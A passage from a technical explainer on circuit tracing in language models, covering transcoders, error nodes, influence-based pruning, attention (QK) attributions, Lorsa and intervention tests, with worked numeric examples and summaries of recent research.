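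The shorter cross-layer graph can also be misleading. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced one another from layer to layer. If the original model also does this, the cross-layer graph omits it.

To measure how much of a model the features capture, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all its MLPs with the transcoder and let attention respond normally. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active for an average token. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They selected prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure excludes the easiest predictions. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% token accuracy for GPT-2 small, with 79 active features per token.

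### Hidden units as an alternative

Ameisen and colleagues also tried keeping only the hidden units above a threshold, but these did worse than transcoders on every measure. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) later found that, in some settings, hidden units give circuits as sparse and faithful as those built from learned features.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) kept only the most active hidden units, around 50 per layer, and trained a linear map to correct each MLP's output. The model's predictions were then closer to the original's than with transcoders, even though the MLP outputs were less accurate. This suggests that some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct has little effect on the model's behaviour.

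Many transcoder features were also near-copies of single hidden units, with almost the same input and output directions. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these features accounted for 58% of all feature activations at 1 billion parameters and 83% at 27 billion. They were much rarer in early layers.

Transcoders had a clear advantage over hidden units on narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for a transcoder feature or hidden unit for each of 1,500 two-word phrases and checked whether it activated most strongly on that phrase. Transcoder features did so for 75.6% of the phrases, and hidden units for almost none. Hidden units also respond to more unrelated things when they are moderately active than when they are most active.

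Hidden units are a reasonable choice for late layers when no good transcoder exists, but in gated MLPs their edges depend on the freezing rule. Transcoder features avoid this problem because each has only one weighted sum.

### The local replacement model and its error nodes

Every transcoder makes some error at each layer, and the errors build up. To graph one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues remove these errors by building a local replacement model. They freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors, and replace the MLPs with the transcoder. They then add a constant at every layer and position, equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's output. If the MLP's output is (4, 1) and the transcoder gives (3.5, 1.2), the constant is (0.5, −0.2). With these constants, every activation and logit matches the original model's.

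Each correction becomes an error node in the graph. It has outgoing edges, because the correction affects later features, but no incoming edges, because the graph doesn't show where the correction came from. The corrections guarantee an exact match however poor the transcoder is. If the transcoder always output zero, the error nodes would contain the MLPs' entire output.

### Computing the edges

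The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

edge = activation of s × frozen weight from s to t.

The frozen weight covers every path from s to t that runs through the residual stream and attention heads without passing through another MLP. In the simplest case, both features are at the same position and no head is involved. If s has the output vector (1, 2), t has the input vector (0.4, 0.1), and the normalisation divisor is 1, the weight is 1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.6. A path between different positions also includes an attention weight and a head's OV matrix. A single backward pass from t computes all the edges into t.

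The following graph has three features (F1, F2 and F3), one embedding, one error node and one logit. Embeddings and error nodes have no activation, so their edges come directly from their vectors.

| Source and target | Activation of source | Frozen weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding to F1 | – | – | 5 |
| F1 to F2 | 5 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Error node to F2 | – | – | −1 |
| F1 to F3 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
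| F2 to F3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| F1 to logit | 5 | 0.4 | 2 |
| F3 to logit | 5 | 1.2 | 6 |

The edges into F2 add up to 2, its pre-activation (the weighted sum before the activation function). The edges into F3 add up to 5, and those into the logit to 8. If there are biases, the edges add up to the pre-activation minus a constant. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) points this out for similar graphs of image generators.

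Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU, an activation function that returns its input unchanged above a learned threshold and zero below it. The activations in the table therefore equal the pre-activations. If the error node had contributed −3 to F2 instead of −1, F2's pre-activation would have been 0, so F2 would not appear in the graph.

A graph can also start from the score of a linear probe instead of a logit, as in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026). A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity in the residual stream. A model that reads a report quoting abuse may recognise the abuse and still continue with a harmless word like "removed". A graph of that word's logit wouldn't explain how the model recognised the abuse. On the same prompts, the paper's probe graphs and logit graphs shared a core of nodes, but each also had many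 that the other lacked.

### Pruning by indirect influence

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. A feature can affect the logit entirely through other features, so keeping only the nodes with large direct edges to the logit could remove important ones. For example, F2 has no edge to the logit, but it supplies most of F3's input.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore measure influence along all paths. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same node, so the edges into each node sum to 1. In the example, F2 gets 0.75 of its input from F1 and 0.25 from the error node. F3 gets 0.2 from F1 and 0.8 from F2, and the logit gets 0.25 from F1 and 0.75 from F3.

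Let A be the table of these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A² then holds the total strength of all two-step paths, A³ that of all three-step paths, and so on. Their sum is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends after a few terms because the graph has no loops. The logit's row of B gives each node's total influence on the logit.

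| Node | Strength of its paths to the logit | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.25 + (0.2 × 0.75) + (0.75 × 0.8 × 0.75) | 0.85 |
| F2 | 0.8 × 0.75 | 0.60 |
| F3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Embedding | 1 × 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Error node | 0.25 × 0.60 | 0.15 |

If the graph includes several possible next tokens, the procedure averages their rows, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. It then keeps the most influential nodes that together account for a chosen share of the total influence, 80% by default. To prune edges, it multiplies each edge's share by the influence of its target and keeps the edges that make up 98% of the total.

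Influence doesn't distinguish between raising and lowering. The error node in the example lowers F2 but has a positive influence of 0.15, so a reader has to check the original edges for the sign.

Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence that starts at embeddings instead of error nodes, which is 0.85 here. The completeness score is the share of all nodes' input that comes from features or embeddings, with each node weighted by its influence and the logit weighted as 1. Only F2 has an error node among its inputs, so the completeness score is

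1 − (0.25 × 0.60) / (1 + 0.85 + 0.60 + 0.75) = 0.95.

The influences in the table add up to 3.2. The embedding, F1 and F3 account for 77% of this, and adding F2 would take the share past 80%, so the default setting drops F2. After pruning, removed nodes also count as errors. Because F3 has lost most of its input, the replacement score falls to 0.40 and the completeness score to 0.72.

Larger graphs lose completeness more gradually. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for one acronym prompt, which the 18-layer model completes to form "IASG".

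| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it much easier to read, but 30% of the weighted input then comes from error nodes or removed nodes. I would use the smaller graph to find the main paths, then check the larger one for any important inputs to those paths that pruning removed.

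### Reading the "DAG" graph

Ameisen and colleagues' main example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The answer is a single token, so the model has to combine the three letters before it produces any output.

The graph is easiest to read backwards from the logit. "DAG" gets positive edges from a "say DAG" feature and from features that promote one letter in a particular position, such as "say D_" and "say _A". A "say DA_" group combines the first two letters. The letter features get their input from features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", so the graph has three main paths, one for each word.

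The word features are at the positions of their words, and the letter features are at the end of the prompt. The edges between them therefore pass through attention heads, which carry information about each word to the last position, where MLPs amplify it. Other edges go directly from the word features to the logit, through attention heads but no further MLP.

Other features affect the answer without supplying a letter. One represents being inside an acronym, and another represents an N at the start of one. Both raise the logit for "DAG", since the model has to produce an acronym and account for the N already in the prompt.

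This description is simpler than the graph itself because each group can contain several features. Three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues merged such features by hand into groups they call supernodes. The "say D_" group contains six features and the "say _A" group contains one.

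They tried to automate the grouping, but no method worked for every case. They also leave necessary but uninteresting features out of their simplified diagrams, and deliberately don't score how complete the diagrams are. A high completeness score for a pruned graph is therefore weak evidence that a diagram drawn from it is complete.

Because attention is frozen, the graph also doesn't show why the heads attended to words such as "Digital".

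### Signs that a graph has failed

Sometimes error nodes supply most of the influence. Ameisen and colleagues studied a model's refusal of a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. The text was unlike most of the transcoder's training data, so the transcoder probably reconstructed the MLPs' outputs badly.

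A low replacement score is the best warning of this, because completeness can stay high when errors build up along a path. For example, if error nodes supply 20% of every node's input, completeness is 0.8 regardless of path length, but the replacement score is 0.8² = 0.64 when every path has two steps and 0.8⁴ = 0.41 when every path has four.

This could explain why cross-layer and per-layer transcoders produced graphs with similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but very different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37) on the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone".

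A path can also stop before it reaches the input, at an influential feature with no substantial incoming edges from other features or embeddings. Pruning may have removed the feature's sources, or the transcoder may have no feature for one step, so an error node takes its place. Early stops are more likely with per-layer transcoders, because one missing feature can break a long chain of similar ones.

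To find out which it is, the researcher can look up the feature's inputs in the unpruned graph. If they are other features, the pruning was too strict. If they are mostly error nodes, changing the threshold won't help, and the researcher needs a better transcoder or different nodes.

### Separating the gate from the linear map

A transcoder feature always writes the same vector, scaled by its activation. In 2025, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues argued in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that this breaks a computation into too many small pieces. For example, their transcoders described addition using separate features for individual cases such as 6 + 9.

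Their alternative, which they call a MOLT, replaces the MLP with a sum of gated matrices:

output = Σ φ(e · x − b) × U V x.

In each term, the vector e and threshold b determine whether the gate opens, φ is an activation function, and the product U V is a fixed matrix. The gate is therefore separate from the linear map U V, much as in an attention head.

Suppose a gate has the value 0.8 and its matrix swaps two entries. The input (3, 1) gives (0.8, 2.4), and the input (1, 3) gives (2.4, 0.8). A transcoder feature can only write multiples of a single vector, so it would take several features to reproduce the swap.

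Lindsey and colleagues tested this on a middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. With the same number of active parts, their smallest MOLTs had a lower error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. On the 18-layer model, MOLTs also responded to small changes in their input more like the original MLP did. One reason is that a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to a small change in at most 50 independent directions, whereas one active matrix in a MOLT can respond in many.

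A matrix has no fixed output vector, so it can't serve as a node as a feature can. Lindsey and colleagues instead use features from another sparse model as nodes and label each edge with the matrices that carried it. These graphs are more cumbersome, and the labels don't always help. In one case, a "France" feature fed a "Paris" feature through a matrix that was also active for France. They describe the work as preliminary, so transcoders remain the easier choice for a first graph.

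### Tools and costs

Most people who want a graph don't need to train anything. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) tested *circuit-tracer*, their open-source version of Ameisen and colleagues' method, on models of up to 14 billion parameters. It loads the transcoders' output vectors from disk only when needed, so it uses about as much graphics memory as the model alone.

The package page for *circuit-tracer* now lists transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 runs on a free Google Colab GPU with 15 GB of memory. Users can also build graphs in a browser on Neuronpedia, which has added graphs that also trace attention (Neuronpedia, 2026).

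Most of the computation in building a graph goes to backward passes, one for each node whose inputs we want. The number of active features grows with the length of the prompt, so *circuit-tracer* includes at most 7,500 feature nodes by default. For image generators, whose graphs have many more positions, Mazur and colleagues allow up to 1,000 backward passes, which takes about 40 minutes on one H100, a high-end GPU. They start at the target and always expand the most influential nodes next.

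Training a new cross-layer transcoder takes far more compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 H100-hours for a transcoder with 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and about 3,844 for one with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version.

Draye, Palit and colleagues (*CLT-Forge*, 2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder with about a million features for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in 17 hours on eight H100s. Storage can also be a problem, because training reuses saved activations from every layer. Compression reduced these from about 20 terabytes to 4. *CLT-Forge* reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for its transcoders on GPT-2 and this Llama model. Before training a new transcoder, it makes sense to build graphs of a few relevant prompts with an existing one and check their replacement scores.

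## Recovering why attention went where it did

A graph with frozen attention doesn't show why a head attended to one position rather than another, and on some prompts that choice is the most interesting part of the computation. To explain it, the researcher also has to trace the scores that determine the attention weights back to features.

### The term that freezing deletes

Let A_j be a head's attention weight on position j, and v_j the vector it copies from there, after the OV part. If we alter something earlier in the network, both can change, and the head's output changes by

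Σ A_j × (change in v_j) + Σ (change in A_j) × (new v_j).

The first term comes from the changed values and the second from the changed attention weights. Freezing the attention pattern sets every change in A_j to zero, which removes the second term.

The earlier two-token example had scores of 2 and 0 and values of 1 and 5. Suppose an edit to token 1 raises its value to 1.5 and its score to 3.

| | Before | After |
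|---|---|---|
| Weight × value, token 1 | 0.88 × 1 | 0.95 × 1.5 |
| Weight × value, token 2 | 0.12 × 5 | 0.05 × 5 |
| Output | 1.48 | 1.67 |

The output rises by 0.19. The changed value adds 0.44, but the changed weights subtract 0.25 because attention shifts to token 1 from token 2, which has the larger value. A frozen graph predicts a rise of 0.44, more than twice the actual rise.

If only a score changes, the first term is zero and the frozen graph predicts no change at all. For small changes, the true rate is

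change in output per unit of score j = A_j × (v_j − output).

For token 1 this is 0.88 × (1 − 1.48) = −0.42, and for token 2 it is +0.42. These rates are accurate only near the current scores. Raising token 1's score by a full unit, from 2 to 3, lowers the output by 0.29 rather than 0.42.

The formula also shows that freezing does little harm when the head would copy the same vector from every position. Each v_j then equals the output, so the rate is zero and it makes no difference where the head attends. The rate is also close to zero when one token has almost all the attention, but the choice of position can still matter. With scores of 10 and 0, the rate for token 1 is about −0.0002, yet lowering its score to −10 would move the output from 1 to 5.

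### Two prompts on which the frozen graph fails

Ameisen and colleagues describe two prompts whose graphs omit the main step. One is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from "Sally" features at the earlier token to "say Sally" features and to the logit, so it effectively shows only that the output "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally".

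Induction heads, which repeat earlier patterns, would attend to "Sally" because it followed an earlier "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues could already trace this mechanism in two-layer models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their own method is arguably a step backwards on such prompts.

The other prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers "B". The graph traces this answer to the token "B" and to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues later found three features that are active on the correct option. Interventions showed that these were crucial to the answer, but the researchers could only guess how they steered attention.

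They defend freezing on the grounds that it separates the question of how the model behaves given its attention patterns from the question of why it has those patterns. They can answer the first question exactly for a given prompt, and attention isn't central in their published case studies. This division is reasonable, but they chose those case studies partly because attention wasn't central, and they also found many prompts on which the graphs were "essentially useless". So we can't tell from their examples how often a frozen graph is enough.

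One warning sign is a graph whose strongest path runs straight from a word in the prompt to that word's logit. Graphing a second prompt with a different correct answer also helps. If we swapped the years so that 1945 became option C, the frozen graph would probably look the same with "C" in place of "B", which would show that it lacks the step that distinguishes the two.

### Splitting a score among pairs of features

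Chen and colleagues' UNPACK, which has separate query and key branches, can show which earlier heads influenced where a later head attended, but it doesn't identify the features involved. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces attention scores to features. It starts from the fact that a score, before the softmax, is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either the query or the key when the other is held fixed.

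They first train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer. It writes the stream at a position as a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by its activation, plus a bias and an error. Let a_i be the activations at the query position, with feature vectors f_i, and let c_j and g_j be the same for the key position. Multiplying out the score gives

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i × c_j × s_ij + terms that involve a bias or an error

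s_ij = f_i · (W_QK g_j) / √d,

where W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices into one. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out the same sum and notes that s_ij depends only on the weights. The potential for two features to attract or repel attention is therefore fixed, and their activations determine how much of it the head uses on a given prompt. Normalisation makes this an approximation unless we freeze the divisor.

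In an invented example, each position has two features. The query position has one for predicting a name and one for the word "Aunt". The key position has one for being a name and one for following "Aunt".

| Query feature | Key feature | Activations | s | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a name | Is a name | 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Expects a name | Follows "Aunt" | 2 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
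| Current word is "Aunt" | Is a name | 1 and 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Current word is "Aunt" | Follows "Aunt" | 1 and 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bias and error terms | | | | 0.6 |
| Total | | | | 4.0 |

Kamath and colleagues call this breakdown a QK attribution. They list the pairs by size and describe each feature, so a reader can see what the head matched.

A position's score alone can't explain its attention weight, because the softmax compares the scores of all the positions. Suppose the text also contains the name "Tom", which doesn't follow "Aunt". Tom's score has every term in the table except the 1.0, so it is 3.0. If the head can attend only to these two names, it gives 73% of its attention to the name after "Aunt" and 27% to Tom. This difference comes entirely from the pair worth 1.0, because the largest pair, worth 3.0, contributes equally to both scores. To explain why a head attended more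 to one position than another, we should subtract the second position's contributions from the first's and rank the differences.

### Linking scores to edges

A model has hundreds of heads, so a researcher also needs to know which of them carried a given edge. Kamath and colleagues compute a head loading for each head, which is the part of the edge that passes through it:

loading = a_s × a_t × v_t · (W_O W_V v_s) × attention weight.

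Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target features, and v_s and v_t are their vectors. If both activations are 1, a head with an OV product of 3 and an attention weight of 0.8 has a loading of 2.4, and a head with a product of 4 and a weight of 0.05 has a loading of 0.2. The first head carries 92% of the combined loading, so its scores are the ones to examine.

This calculation works only if each edge crosses a single attention layer. In a transcoder graph, an edge can span many layers, and its value is a sum over a huge number of paths through different heads, so you can't tell from that value which heads mattered.

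The solution is to cut the paths by placing feature nodes at every layer. Kamath and colleagues tried three ways of doing this.

- Multi-token transcoders replace attention layers with features that travel through a learned combination of heads.
- Sparse autoencoders on the output of each attention layer can be combined with ordinary transcoders for the MLPs.
- Sparse autoencoders on the residual stream give features at every layer, with edges only between adjacent layers.

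They chose residual-stream autoencoders. With the other two methods, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph.

However, edges then have to cross the original MLPs again, so they are no longer linear. Kamath and colleagues warn that the resulting attributions may be uninterpretable or apply only to the exact prompt being analyzed. The graphs also become longer, because a feature that stays active from layer 5 to layer 15 needs a node in each of those layers.

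### What the attributions showed

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carried the edges from "Sally" to the final "Aunt". According to the QK attributions, these heads combined two heuristics, searching for any name and searching for names of aunts or uncles.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the keys that these heads used to compute their scores, leaving the features' other effects in place. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This is good evidence that the features mattered because they affected where the heads attended.

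Another group of heads gave "Sally" the information that it followed "Aunt". Their attention scores came mostly from "first name" features in the query and "title preceding a name" features in the key, which are active on words such as "Aunt" and "Mr."

With the name "Aunt Mary Sue", two independent matches contributed to the head's attention. When the model reached the second "Mary", features for "Mary" matched features for the token after "Mary", as the standard account of induction predicts. Features for names of aunts and uncles also matched each other. The cross terms between the two kinds of feature were weak, so no single pair of features could have explained where the head attended.

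On the multiple-choice prompt, the heads had a general tendency to attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, which was stronger when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Weakening these features on option B and adding them to A or C changed the model's answer. The "correct answer" features came from features for the question and for 1945 as the end of the war, but error nodes obscured the earlier steps. The method explained how the model found the option it had marked as correct, but only partly explained how the model marked that option.

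The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that it does this by working out that bananas are yellow and then comparing that with the colour in the question, which is how they had expected it to work.

They found that two groups of heads compared the stated colour with the banana directly. At the colour word, both groups could attend back to "banana". A "concordance head" that did so activated a feature for plausible properties of things, which led to "Yes", while a "discordance head" that did so activated a feature for discordant statements, which led to "No".

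| Effect on attention to "banana" | Concordance heads | Discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow in the query, banana in the key | raises it | lowers it |
| Red in the query, banana in the key | lowers it | raises it |

A frozen graph would obscure this mechanism. In both prompts, the edges start from similar features at "banana", many of them generic, such as features for nouns that follow a description. The small differences between these features don't explain the opposite answers. The prompts differ mainly in which heads carry the edges, and the pairs of features that produce the attention scores explain that difference.

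Kamath and colleagues tested this on the yellow prompt by weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one, again only in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head could also reverse the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" with concordance heads took a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" with discordance heads. They suggest that an answer may have to pass several checks to count as correct, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

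The same heads seem to check sums. On "18+5=23?", a query feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5 matched the 5 in the question and raised the concordance heads' scores. When the question had a 6 instead, the feature's interaction with the 6 lowered those scores and raised the discordance heads' scores. Again, there was no clear sign that the model first computed the sum. These examples make it plausible that the heads do something fairly general, but Kamath and colleagues haven't established what range of properties the heads can check.

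### What the method leaves open

The softmax comparison is still done by hand. Kamath and colleagues can compute attributions, including negative ones, for every position, but they have no automatic way to find which competing positions matter. On a long prompt, a head may have attended to one position because something lowered the scores of a thousand others.

There are also many pairs to inspect, since a head with 100 active features at each position has 10,000 pairs for every query position and key position. Adding up all the pairs that share a feature shortens the list, but it can hide terms that cancel. In the invented example, the "current word is Aunt" feature totals 0.4, although its two pairs contribute −0.6 and 1.0. It is safer to use the totals to find important features and then inspect their individual pairs. Draye and colleagues' retraining, which closes most attention edges,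 would leave fewer heads and positions to inspect, but the explanation would then apply to the retrained model.

Heads can also compensate for one another, so an intervention on one head can fail to have the expected effect even if the attribution was right. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many to get the same effect. They suspect that, without the freezing, later heads attended to "Sally" when earlier ones stopped, much like the backup in McGrath and colleagues' toy model.

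Attention can also depend on position. Many models use rotary embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an amount that depends on its token's position. The attention score then depends partly on the distance between the two tokens, which no feature in the residual stream represents. For example, if a text mentions two aunts, the model should probably attend to the more recent one, but Kamath and colleagues leave open how it would do so.

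The attributions also depend on the quality of the autoencoders. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes a way to find matching query and key features without training a sparse model, which could serve as a check. Kamath and colleagues report a few case studies, mostly on one model, which don't show how often their method would succeed on randomly chosen prompts.

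### Replacing the attention layer

QK attributions explain the original heads one at a time. A single head may be the wrong unit, because several heads can share one function and one head can have several. Researchers call this attention superposition. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found evidence for it in *Progress on Attention*, using multi-token transcoders on an 18-layer model. When they tied each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and more of its features connected seemingly unrelated tokens.

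Jermyn and colleagues also tried to train a wide attention layer with many simple heads to imitate an original layer. Some of the new heads were interpretable, but the researchers couldn't solve the training problems. They concluded that the approach could probably work but wouldn't be easy.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, got a version of this idea to work. They call it Lorsa, short for low-rank sparse attention. It is roughly to an attention layer what a transcoder is to an MLP. Each Lorsa head copies one number from each position and writes along one fixed direction:

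activation at position i = Σ_j A_ij × (w_v · x_j)

output at position i = Σ (activation × w_o), over the K heads with the largest activations.

The head in the two-token example has this form. Its activation is 1.48, of which 0.88 comes from token 1 and 0.60 from token 2. A Lorsa head can thus serve as a node whose activation we can divide among source positions.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
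|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate query–key circuits per layer | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters per layer, original and Lorsa | 2.25 million and 18 million | 64 million and 512 million |

One Lorsa head in Pythia repeats the word "you". Its queries respond to features for the current word, and its keys respond to a "you" that followed the same word earlier, such as the "you" in an earlier "thank you". Two of Pythia's original heads share this function almost equally, so an attribution for either one would cover only about half of it. Roughly half of Pythia's Lorsa heads come mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more.

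In Llama, six Lorsa heads fetch the numbers in "36+62=". Of the three that attend to the first number, one responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. The other three heads narrow down the second number in the same way.

Lorsa imitates attention reasonably well. When He and colleagues tested it with different starting weights, it left 11.2% to 12.4% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained. They also had GPT-4o write a description of each head and then use it to predict the head's behaviour. In 24 comparisons with sparse autoencoders of the same size on Pythia, Lorsa scored higher in 6 and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. Its heads are therefore about as easy to interpret as autoencoder features. Most of the heads were inactive, though, which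 wastes much of the computation.

A Lorsa graph still needs QK attributions because each head still computes its attention pattern with a softmax. These attributions are less specific than the rest of the graph because groups of heads share a query–key circuit. He et al. found that Lorsa performed much worse with smaller circuits, so they kept the circuits at full size and shared them to save parameters. In Pythia, the 64 Lorsa heads that share a circuit all have the same attention pattern, so the QK scores can't explain why one of them was active and another was not.

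Lorsa's attention patterns may also differ from the original model's. In the tests of starting weights, keeping the original query and key weights fixed gave the highest error, 12.4%. When He and colleagues let training change these weights, the error fell to 11.2%. Lorsa evidently reproduces the output better when it attends somewhat differently, so it may attend to a token for a different reason than the original model does. In early attempts, He and colleagues also found no Lorsa heads that influence the queries or keys of other heads, although induction in the original model depends on this influence.

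### Complete replacement models

In February 2026, OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University, announced models that combine Lorsa with transcoders, according to the package page for the team's *Llamascopium*. The team calls them complete replacement models because they replace both the attention layers and the MLPs. Every attention layer has its own nodes, so there are no long chains of heads to trace.

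Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes how users can build these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B in a browser. Triangles represent Lorsa heads and circles represent transcoder features. Selecting a triangle shows which query and key features contributed most to its attention, individually and in pairs. The page doesn't report how closely the replacement matches Qwen, so users should check how much of each graph depends on reconstruction errors. This check matters more when both kinds of layer are approximate, because errors in one feed into the other.

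In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders and Lorsa for Leela Chess Zero, a network that plays at grandmaster level even without searching ahead. Each token is a square on the board. Three chess players rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how consistent each feature's activations were. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and the original MLP's hidden units 2.05. The players didn't see which squares the Lorsa features attended to, so the comparison may understate how interpretable those features are.

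Lin and colleagues compute their edges by subtracting a feature's contribution from the residual stream, running the rest of the model normally, without freezing attention, and measuring how much each later feature changes. The result includes the effects of changes in both values and attention weights but doesn't separate them, and the method requires a separate run for each source feature.

Lin and colleagues examined a chess position in which the queen can checkmate on h7, supported by a bishop on d3. Three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carried information about the bishop from d3 to h7. When the researchers set these features' attention from h7 to d3 to zero, the probability of the winning move fell from 28.75% to 23.35%. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution from the residual stream lowered it to 0.7%. The smaller drop is the better estimate of how much the model relied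 on this connection, because the stronger intervention does more than remove the features and may push the model into states it never normally reaches.

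## Testing the graph by changing the network's activations

A per-prompt graph divides up the values that a network computed on one run, but it doesn't show what the network would have computed if one of those values had been different. Any claim that the output depends on a node is therefore a hypothesis until someone changes the node's value and runs the network again.

The graph can be wrong even for the small network y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1). At (3, 1), the graph has an edge of +1 from x1 and an edge of −1 from x2, so the network computes x1 − x2 when its gates are frozen. The table shows what happens as we lower x1.

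| Change to x1 | New input | Frozen map | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (3, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| −2 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | (0, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| −4 | (−1, 1) | −2 | 2 |

The frozen map is exact until x1 falls below x2, when both gates flip. The network cannot produce the predicted −1, because its output is never negative.

The size of the change matters as much as the choice of node. Lowering x1 by 1 would confirm the graph, but lowering it by 4 would leave y at 2 and suggest that x1 has no effect. Testing several sizes shows how large the change can be before the graph's prediction fails.

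### The frozen run and the free run

A basic test has four steps.

1. Choose a node and a definite change to it, such as setting a feature's activation from 5 to 0.
2. Apply the change with all the gates frozen. The result is the graph's prediction.
3. Apply the same change in the original model and let every gate respond.
4. Compare the two results at the logit and at the nodes along the way.

The free run has to use the original model, because a graph built with transcoders describes a local replacement model. Mazur and colleagues point out that an experiment inside the replacement model can only confirm that the graph is consistent with the model it came from. They therefore removed features one at a time from the original image generator and compared the effects with each feature's influence in the graph.

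The three-feature graph from the section on building graphs shows how much the predictions can differ. F1 has an activation of 5, and the logit is 8. If we remove F1 and freeze everything, including the features' own gates, F2 falls from 2 to −1, F3 from 5 to −2 and the logit to −2.4. In the replacement model, F2 and F3 can switch off, so they and the logit fall only to 0. We can't tell from either calculation how the original model would respond.

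### What a mismatch points to

When the frozen and free runs of the same network differ, at least one gate has changed. How they differ suggests which kind of gate changed.

| Cause | Typical sign |
|---|---|
| A hidden unit's gate flipped | The prediction holds for small changes and fails beyond a certain size |
| An attention pattern moved | A node receives more or less from positions whose own vectors haven't changed |
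| A normalisation divisor changed | Many later nodes change by a common factor, including some with no edge from the altered node |
| Later parts compensated | The first nodes on the path change as predicted, but the logit moves much less |

The divisor is the easiest to overlook. In the earlier RMSNorm example with the entries 3 and 4, a unit that uses only the first entry receives 0.85. If we remove the part that wrote the 4, the unit still receives 0.85 in the frozen run. In the free run, the root mean square drops from 3.54 to 2.12, so the unit receives 1.41. The removed part strongly affects the unit through the divisor, even though it has no edge to the unit.

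Later parts can compensate only through their own gates, so compensation isn't a separate mechanism, but it does need a different check. In McGrath and colleagues' toy model, a backup switches on when the main part fails, so the output alone would suggest that the main part does nothing. Recording the intermediate nodes shows that the main part did respond and that something else compensated.

The researcher can find the cause directly by freeing one kind of gate at a time. In this invented example, removing a feature lowers the logit as follows.

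| Gates that can respond | Drop in the logit |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0 |
| Hidden units | 3.6 |
| Hidden units and attention patterns | 1.5 |
| All, including normalisation divisors | 1.2 |

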